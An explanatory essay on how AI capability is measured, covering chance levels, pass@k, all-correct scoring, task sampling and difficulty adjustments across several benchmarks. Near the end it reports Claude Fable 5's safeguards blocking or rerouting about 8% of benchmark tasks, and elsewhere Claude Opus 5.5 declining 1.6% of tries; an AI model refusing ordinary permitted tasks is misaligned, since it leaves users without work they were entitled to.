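A comparison with blind search shows how large the difference could be. If testing a candidate took one operation, the best of a trillion random trials would average about 41 bits, slightly more than the first mind achieved. Reaching 80 bits by blind search would take about 1.2 × 10^24 trials, or 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used. Comparing the number of operations each mind uses with the number blind search would need, as Chis-Ciure and Levin do, therefore works much better here than dividing bits by operations.

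Neither method helps with Ord's tasks. A program that prints a constant string gets 9,999,999 bits for very little computation, so it looks even more impressive after an adjustment for resources. These adjustments measure how much a solver saves compared with random choice, and the saving is largest when a rare outcome is easy to reach.

Yudkowsky still wanted to take resources into account, because otherwise natural selection might look as intelligent as human engineers. He argued that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. But he recognized that this comparison ranks the engineers higher and doesn't measure by how much. He thought he might have to accept a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking.

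If two programs find equally good answers, and one uses half the time but twice the memory, neither is more efficient in every respect. Market prices could convert time and memory into money. Yudkowsky objected that using them leaves the valuing of resources to investors, who may do it badly. Market prices also don't help us measure the intelligence of the economy itself, since the economy produces them.

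The ranking can also change with the resources available. A commenter asked whether a human mind would work even slightly better with ten times the memory, and suggested measuring how well a mind uses additional resources. One mind could rank above another with a trillion operations but below it with two trillion, and a single ratio wouldn't show this.

### Tyler's alternatives

A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. We can observe a mind's power through its effects on the world without knowing how it searches, whereas effort depends heavily on the search method. Tyler's preferred measures are all measures of effort. They don't require anyone to know about the unexplored parts of a space, and they avoid his complaint that the bit count mostly reflects the size of the space. But each needs some choices of its own:

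| Measure | What it counts | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Candidates tested | What counts as a test, and what feedback it gives |
| Generations | Rounds of tests, each of which waits for the previous results | How many tests can run at once |
| Time | Time until the solver finds an answer | The hardware, and whether preparation counts |
| Cost | Money or other resources spent | Prices, and whether to include building the solver |

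These measures can rank methods differently. On the hill with a million cells, the walker tests at most about 8,000 cells, in up to 1,000 rounds. Exhaustive search tests all million cells but can do so in a single round. If each test takes a second, then on one machine the walker needs up to about two hours, while exhaustive search needs about eleven and a half days. With a million machines, exhaustive search finishes in one second, while the walker still needs up to 17 minutes.

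All four measures also need a definition of success and a choice of problems. Tyler thought that people assessing a solver usually want to know how well it does on randomly selected problems from a specified class, and that people assessing a problem want to know how easy it is for a particular solver or a population of solvers. Scales that rate AI tasks by how long they take people use the same idea of difficulty.

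Measures of effort are hard to apply to solvers that fail. A walker stuck on a lower peak in the mountain range never reaches the summit, so there is no number of trials to report. Its optimization power is still 11 bits, based on the height it reached. We could instead count the trials it needs to reach some lower altitude, but the result would depend on the altitude we chose.

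## Answer formats and chance levels in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Its answer format determines the outcome space for each question. With four options, a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, so a correct answer counts as 2 bits of optimization. With ten options it counts as 3.3 bits, and with a free five-digit answer, which has 100,000 possible values, 16.6 bits. A perfect score on 100 questions therefore counts as 200, 332 or 1,661 bits, even if the questions require the same knowledge in each format.

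Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers instead of bits. Adding answer options can lower this percentage, even though each correct answer then counts for more bits. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and guesses the rest at random. On average, it will score 40% with four options per question and 28% with ten.

| Format | Perfect score | Score of a model that knows 20% | Bits for that score |
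|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 200 bits | 40% | 10.5 |
| Ten options | 332 bits | 28% | 21.5 |
| Five-digit answer | 1,661 bits | 20% | 263 |

The last column ranks sets of answers by the number correct, so the success set for 40% contains every set with at least 40 correct answers. As the format makes guessing harder, the percentage falls and the number of bits rises, even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

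The score expected from random guessing is the *chance level*. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s) × chance. Solving for s gives the usual correction for guessing:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 with four options and (0.28 − 0.10)/0.90 with ten, which both equal 20%. The correction removes the average effect of guessing but not the variation due to luck. Over 80 guesses, luck typically moves the corrected score by about 5 percentage points with four options and 3 with ten, which is one reason to prefer more options.

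### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or finds all the options equally likely. If two of the four options are absurd, the model in the example guesses between the other two and scores 60%. The formula then gives 47% as the share of answers the model knows.

Partial knowledge causes a similar error. A model that can always rule out exactly half of the options scores 50% with four options and 20% with ten. The corrected scores are 33% and 11%, although the model can't identify any answer with certainty. Ruling out half of the options provides 1 bit of information per question in either format, so bits are the more consistent measure here.

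Biased guessing changes the expected score only if the answer key is biased too. Always choosing option C has an expected score of 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions. If C is correct 35% of the time, a model that knows 20% of the answers and otherwise chooses C scores 48%, or 31% after the correction. If the model leaves the rest blank instead, the correction underestimates what it knows, lowering its score from 20% to −7%.

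MMLU, a benchmark released in 2020, has four-option questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. MMLU-Pro, a 2024 successor, raised the number of options to ten, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%. By 2025, leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam*, released that year, is a harder test that mixes multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On questions outside its training set, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Under the standard correction for guessing, these scores would imply that the model knew 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro, even though it never saw the questions.

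The extra options therefore did little to make guessing harder for this model. Its score of 41% is what random guessing would achieve with about 2.4 options. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote additional wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell apart from correct ones. If we use the trained guesser as the baseline instead of random choice, the value of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro falls from 3.3 bits to 1.3, slightly less than the 1.4 bits for MMLU by the same measure.

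The 41% score on MMLU-Pro shows that the nominal chance level can be far below what a guesser could achieve. Ordinary models don't necessarily gain that much from clues in the options. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when it saw only the options, and a model that also sees the question may not use such clues at all.

### Taking the options away

A more direct remedy is to ask the question without answer options. Grading is then difficult because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues gave a second language model the question, the response and a reference answer, and asked it whether the response matched the reference.

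They used a statistic called Scott's π to measure how well this method and others agreed with trustworthy grades. Scott's π has the same form as the correction for guessing, but it replaces the score with the observed rate of agreement and the chance level with the rate of agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions whose answers a program can check, multiple-choice grades for one model had a π of only 0.26. About 85% of the errors gave the model credit for a problem it couldn't solve without the options. Grades based on matching responses to a reference answer had a π of 0.97, even when a very small model did the matching. Grades from a much larger model that had no reference answer had a π of 0.72.

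People graded 800 answers written in ordinary language by four models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent grading models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Removing the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by over 20% and changed the order of several models. A correction based only on the number of options would keep the models in the same order.

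Many multiple-choice questions can't be used as free-response questions because they make sense only with their options ("Which of these is ..."), and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they considered. They also didn't test whether the grader would accept a response that lists several possible answers, which would give the model several guesses at once.

### One success in many tries

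Some evaluations openly allow several guesses. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI researchers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A random guess is right one time in 1,000, so a correct answer on the first try is worth about 10 bits. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance that at least one is right rises to about 64%, so success is worth only 0.64 bits.

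*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a set of probability questions whose correct answers took only 30 different values. An ordinary language model solved every question when it had 8,192 tries. Random guessing among the 30 values would succeed about 97% of the time within just 100 tries.

Pass@k still makes sense when there is a way to recognize a correct answer. For example, if a program has to pass a set of tests, a user can generate 100 versions and keep one that passes. Pass@k is harder to interpret as a measure of what a model can do, and that interpretation was the central issue in a 2025 dispute.

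### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* is a common way to train models to reason. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This clearly improves performance on a single try, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

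Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in some cases allowing 1,024 or more tries per problem. The trained models did better on one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the single-try score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. They concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already reach, but adds no new ones and makes some old ones unreachable.

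The researchers anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. In mathematics, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, it did so for five of six, not counting an ambiguous case. These checks make it hard to attribute the whole result to luck, but the AIME sample is tiny, and a model can guess an AIME answer by chance if it tries many times.

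Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied by narrowing the success set. Under their measure, *CoT-Pass@k*, an attempt succeeds only if both its final answer and its written reasoning ("chain of thought") are correct. A language model judged each piece of reasoning several times. On five mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up as before. Under the new measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 tries. The effect was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

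This reply depends on a judge that can spot bad reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested that by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. One test changed one number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. Two larger judges did no better at noticing the change. They mostly rejected solutions with a wrong final answer, which ordinary pass@k already excludes.

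Taşaltı and colleagues also found that requiring approved reasoning lowered the scores of an older generation of models by 19.7 points on average, but those of newer models by only 4.1. The older models belong to the family that Wen and colleagues studied. The judges evidently objected to something in those models' solutions, perhaps because many contained hardly any argument, which is a more obvious flaw than a planted error in one number. The audit therefore doesn't refute the lead that Wen and colleagues found, but approved solutions can't be counted as verified.

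Dragoi and colleagues measure how often a model succeeds, without judging its reasoning. *Cover@τ* is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, and model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both score 50% on a single try. If one success in ten tries is enough, A scores 99.9% and B still scores 50%. If we require success on at least 80% of tries, A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

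Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\; d\tau$$

The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1). For 1,024 tries, that is about 0.1%, the same as the success rate of random guessing on AIME. Pass@1,024 therefore gives most of its weight to success rates so low that skill is hard to tell from luck.

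The trained models have a larger advantage at higher thresholds. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the original model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

Later work also suggests that a fall in pass@k can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a model had failed on all 256 tries before training. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers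 trained only on problems that the model had just failed on all eight practice tries, and pass@256 rose above its original level on difficult benchmarks.

The losses also have a plausible explanation. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight training attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Training then has no correct answer to reinforce on that problem, while practice on easier problems keeps making the model's answers less varied. The rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

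These results support Yue and colleagues' finding that ordinary training loses some rare solutions, but not the stronger conclusion that it adds no new ones.

### Sudden jumps and partial credit

A single attempt can also have a stricter or looser definition of success. Suppose a model has to produce a number and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. An all-or-nothing score gives credit only if every digit is right:

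| Accuracy per digit | Five-digit answer exactly right | Ten-digit answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Steady progress in the first column looks like a late, sudden jump in the last column because all-or-nothing scoring merges every wrong answer into one outcome. A wrong answer with nine correct digits gets the same score as one with none.

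Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two scoring rules: exact match, or a multiple-choice score that credits only the top-ranked option. When they rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size.

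Du, Zeng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some jumps don't depend on the scoring rule. They compared models by how well they predicted text during training instead of by size. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, scores stayed near chance until prediction reached a certain quality, then began to rise. The same threshold appeared with smoother scores, which use the probability a model assigns to the right answer. So a sudden jump under an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but some jumps remain under smoother scores.

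Partial credit is more useful for predicting how later models will do, while all-or-nothing scoring is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the current model. Someone who needs a correct bank balance, for example, gains little from nine correct digits out of ten.

### Being right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied an all-or-nothing rule to repeated tries. Their 544 questions, which are easy for people but come from a pool that some models had already stumbled on, form 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different details, such as other names or a rearranged picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers scored these answers under several definitions of success:

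| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 16 tries across a family | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Any of four tries at a question | 97.9% | 97.0% | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| A single try | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 68.7% |
| All four tries at a question | 97.5% | 93.8% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| All 16 tries across a family | 92.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% | 18.6% |

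The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. All four models in the table have nearly perfect scores under the loosest definition of success, but the best scores about five times as high as the worst under the strictest.

The strictest score is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six for each question are all correct. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible draws exclude it, so one wrong answer among the 24 for a family cuts that family's score from 1 to 1/3.

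Even so, the models did much better than their single-try scores alone would suggest, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. If every try had the same independent chance of success, Gemini 4 Carbon would get all 16 right only 49% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 only 23%. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect score to questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half to questions it got right only sometimes. More tries would help only with the questions it sometimes got right.

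Redefining success can change the ranking of models as well as the gaps between their scores. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon on single tries (96.1% against 95.6%) and slightly worse when all 16 tries had to be right (79.1% against 80.5%), although both differences are within the margin of error. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of tries, and counting these as correct would raise its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

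Requiring a model to be right on every try nearly eliminates success by guessing. On a four-option question, a random guesser has a 25% chance of being right on one try and a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries, but only a 0.4% chance of being right on all four. The all-correct score is also more relevant when nobody checks a model's work, whereas the at-least-one-correct score suits a user who can recognize a good answer.

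However, the strict scores can't be compared with human scores. Four people each answered the first question of every family once, and they were right 91% of the time on the questions that stayed in the exam. They weren't asked to answer all four questions in each family four times, so we can't tell whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

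## Which tasks a benchmark samples

A benchmark score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, and it can change with a different set. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the *reference class problem*.

### One case in many classes

A *reference class* is the population in which we count how often something happens. Suppose half of 60-year-old smokers live to 80, and 85% of 60-year-old marathon runners do. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both classes, as well as to those of women, city dwellers and people with her blood type. The frequency of living to 80 may differ between these classes, and no fact about her determines which class to use.

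In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that all the main accounts of probability face versions of this problem unless they are too uninformative to guide anyone's decisions, though people often attribute it only to accounts that define probability as frequency. His answer is that probabilities are always relative to a condition. The woman has one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no single chance that holds independently of such conditions. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which probability to act on.

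The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This doesn't help with a woman who smokes and runs if researchers have large samples of smokers and of runners but data on hardly anyone who is both. The narrowest class of all contains only the woman herself, and the frequency of the outcome in that class will be either 0 or 1.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when there are many predictions. For example, if one forecast gives thousands of people a 50% chance of some outcome and another gives the same people 85%, the number who have that outcome will show that at least one forecast is wrong, but it won't settle the chance for any single person.

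Benchmarks raise the same problem. Suppose system A solves 90% of coding tasks and 20% of design tasks, while system B solves 70% and 50%.

| Share of coding tasks | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 66% |
| 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 30% | 41% | 56% |

Neither system changes from row to row. In general,

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\, s_t$$

where s is the system's success rate on tasks of type t, and w is the share of such tasks in the benchmark. If A were better at both types, no choice of shares could put B ahead.

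Real models can also change places. On the score that requires a model to be right on every try, Kelly and colleagues give Claude Fable 5.2 73.7% overall and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 68.9%. But Hydrogen leads on mathematical and algorithmic questions (93.3% against 83.3%) and trails on visual ones (47.9% against 62.4%). Mathematical and algorithmic questions make up 29% of the exam. If they made up more than about 52%, with the rest in their current proportions, Hydrogen would have the higher score. (The margins of error are wide, and those of the two models overlap in both categories.)

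### Giving every problem equal weight

One way to avoid choosing the shares would be to give every possible problem equal weight, as the "no free lunch" theorems do. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of values. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a value. An algorithm tests one candidate at a time, never repeating one, and can use the values it has seen to choose the next. Let d be the sequence of values it has seen after m tests. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

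$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers all possible functions from X to Y. The two algorithms therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the values they see.

For example, if three candidates are each worth 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. One algorithm tests candidates 1 and 2, and another tests candidates 1 and 3. The table shows how often each algorithm finds a 1.

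| Problems | Tests 1 and 2 | Tests 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates 1 and 2 have equal values | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Candidates 1 and 2 have different values | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The tie disappears as soon as one group of problems is more common than the other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real systems are equally good, because nobody faces all possible problems equally often. Wolpert and Macready say this themselves. They describe performance as a matter of how well an algorithm is aligned with the distribution of problems, which is the same idea as the weighted sum for benchmarks. (Legg and Hutter's weights also break the tie, but in a way that depends on the reference machine.)

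The theorem also leaves out computing time. It applies only to solvers whose information about a problem comes entirely from testing candidates, so it does not cover a language model that is given the question first.

Wolpert and Macready add that structure in real problems justifies choosing a particular algorithm only if the algorithm suits that structure. They therefore warn against generalizing from good results on a few sample problems. This warning applies to benchmarks even though the equal weights don't.

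### Questions chosen because a model failed

Benchmark designers often leave out tasks that current models can already do, since these don't help distinguish between models. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Finally, they kept an initial question and its variants only if at least three of the four human testers solved the initial question.

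The last filter raised the human score, which was 80.3% on all 315 initial questions and 91% on the 136 that survived this filter and a later quality check. Some of this rise would have happened by chance. If each person had had an 80% chance of solving each question, keeping only the questions that at least three of four people solved would have raised the average to 87.5%.

For models, selection works in the opposite direction. Suppose a panel of models is tested on 10,000 easy questions, and at least one model gets the answer wrong on 200 of them. A new model that gets ten of those 200 wrong and every other question right scores 95% on an exam made up of the 200, but 99.9% on the full set.

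Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so the filter didn't target those models' mistakes. But models share weaknesses. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions in the family.

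GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% therefore describes short questions that people find easy and that some model got wrong in mid-2026. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these aren't a uniform sample of everyday queries, so the score doesn't mean the model gets 2% of ordinary requests wrong. It also can't be extended to tasks that use tools, which the exam excludes. Some simple skills are missing too, because three of the 23 planned categories, including calculations with dates, had no families left after the filtering.

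The mix of questions also affects how models compare with people. Across 19 categories, those harder for people tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects, which people found easy. A benchmark with more logic questions and fewer counting questions would make the models look better relative to people.

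Selecting for failure can also raise the share of faulty questions in a benchmark, because a model that answers correctly gets no credit when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. If the designers keep only the questions that models fail, the faulty share rises to about 9%.

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible official answers, so a perfect physicist would score only about 84% on them. All 99 were text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam. In Humanity's First Exam, the quality check removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, for faults such as ambiguity and wrong answers.

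### Projects from a freelance market

To get closer to real work, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and interactive charts, most of which clients had paid for. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judged the agent's work to be at least as good and acceptable to a reasonable client.

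In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for the company's model of that name, released in November.

Only part of this rise comes from the models themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that newer models also had stronger *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use files and tools. In the original tests, changing only the scaffolding raised GPT-5's score from 0.8% to 1.7%. But customers would use scaffolding too, and a sixteenfold rise is strong evidence that AI agents have become much better at this kind of project.

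One freelancer could complete each project from a written brief, and an evaluator could view the result in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and ended up with 23. They left out work that requires a team, contact with clients or a long wait for results. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects.

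Leaving out content writing probably lowered the score and made later progress look faster. Suppose content writing made up a fifth of all projects, and AI succeeded at 80% of it throughout the period. Including it would raise the 2025 score from 2.5% to 18% and the 2026 score from 41.3% to 49%, so the score would have less than tripled between the two years. Excluding work with clients and teams may have raised the score, if AI is worse at such work.

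Mazeika and colleagues argue that their projects are far closer to the real market than earlier benchmarks were. The projects' average completion time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. But they compared types of work using a list of Upwork's categories, not the number of jobs in each, and they note that actual jobs lean more toward software.

Counting dollars instead of projects also changes the results. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned $858, compared with GPT-5's $1,180.

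In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with practical usefulness, but warn that high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole digital professions. The 41.3% is therefore not the share of remote work that AI can do, and is even further from the share of remote workers it could replace.

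### Whether the tasks match the label

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded. Their agreement shows that the grading was consistent, but not that the projects represent remote labor.

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, or using whatever tasks are easy to get. The paper's example is the reuse of questions from the AIME, an exam students take without calculators. The numbers in these questions keep the arithmetic simple, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well when the arithmetic is harder. A convenience sample can still be representative, but nobody can check this unless the designers say which population of tasks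 it is meant to represent. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

A model can also change its own sample by refusing tasks. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked some requests or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Suppose a model refuses 8% of tasks and solves 80% of the rest. It scores 80% if the testers leave out the refused tasks, 73.6% if they count them as failures, and 77.6% if a second model solves half of them. Fable 5's rank dropped when testers counted refusals as failures. Counting them this way seems right for a user who needs every task done, while leaving them out better indicates what the model could do without the safeguards.

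Models compared on the same benchmark sometimes face different tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists 76.3% for its own Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, the two companies' models were scored on different tasks. The gap could therefore reflect the tasks as well as the models.

### When benchmarks agree

Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their questions and report a rank correlation of 0.97 between this subset and the full exam. They drew the subset from the same pool and designed it to cover every category and level of difficulty, so the correlation shows that a short exam can stand in for a longer one of the same kind. It is not enough to support the common argument that the choice of tasks hardly matters because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

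A comparison between categories is a better test. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between the all-correct scores for mathematical and visual questions is 0.90. The defense therefore works well for a group that ranges from the strongest models to small, cheap ones. But among the nine models ranked fourth to twelfth overall, the correlation is only about 0.34. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, ties for fifth among the 18 models on mathematical questions but is twelfth on visual ones. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each category has only a few dozen families.

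Even benchmarks with the same label can rank similar models differently. Anthropic's table includes two tests of "agentic coding", in which a model works on software by itself. The tests rank five models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.9, but Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on one (45.5% against 42.8%) and lower on the other (62.3% against 65.5%).

The table gives percentage scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ten benchmarks. Opus 5.5 leads on seven, and by 2.2 points on average. Without three of the benchmarks (Humanity's Last Exam, a robotics test and one test of office work), GPT-6 Astra would lead by 1 point on average. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5, chose the benchmarks.

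Correlation also doesn't measure how often a model will succeed. Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the table on both a computer-use test and the Remote Labor Index, but it scored 89.3% on the first and 41.3% on the second.

Strong correlations are enough to tell a much better model from a much worse one. To choose between similar models, a user would do better to weight the scores for each type of task by how often that type comes up in their own work. As with Reichenbach's rule, the difficulty is that narrower classes contain fewer cases. The Remote Labor Index averages only about ten projects per category. If a model completes four out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 17% to 69%.

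## Adjusting scores for difficulty

Even a benchmark with a sensible mix of tasks can give easy and hard tasks equal weight. A system that solves ten easy coding problems and fails ten hard ones scores 50%, as would one that did the reverse. Counting bits doesn't fix this, because success can be rare under random choice and still be easy to achieve. Researchers have tried to account for difficulty using human scores, human working time, the success rates of many AI systems, the number of actions a solver takes, and the length and running time of programs.

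### Between random and human play

Atari video games became a standard test of AI in the 2010s. Some games award points one at a time and others by the thousand, so an average of raw scores means little. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind rescaled each game so that random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

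This has the same form as the correction for guessing, with a human score in place of a perfect one. But the human tester scored barely above random play in some games. The table uses DeepMind's reference scores, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses.

| Game | Random | Human | Perfect | Normalized score for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
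| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 | 833% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,994% |

In Boxing, the denominator is only 12 points, so each extra point adds about 8 percentage points. An agent that plays Breakout perfectly and the other two games at random has a mean score of 998%, about ten times the human score, but a median score of 0%.

The top endpoint also depends on who plays. *Improving Weak World Models* describes the reference scores as those of a professional, while Toromanoff and colleagues (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same baseline a beginner's. The player was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice per game, so both labels make sense. Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 games and normalized them with the usual formula. The records had a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%, compared with 200%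 and 800% for Rainbow, a strong agent of the time.

Both scales set random play at zero, so an agent's score against the record is its usual score divided by the record's usual score. If the record in some game is 4,400% of the human level, an agent at 200% of the human level scores 4.5% against the record. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) uses world records to dispute the claim that an agent was superhuman because it had beaten the usual baseline in all 57 games of a standard set. *GDI* (2021) also caps each game's score at 200% of the record, so that a few games can't dominate the average.

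World records are the better standard for judging whether an agent surpasses every human, but a poor one for typical human ability, since a record may reflect years of practice on one game. Neither standard measures how hard it is to get from one score to the next. An agent might need an hour of practice to go from 0% to 50% and a year to go from 50% to 100%.

### How long the task takes a person

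METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the person's working time, not the model's.

To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

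$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

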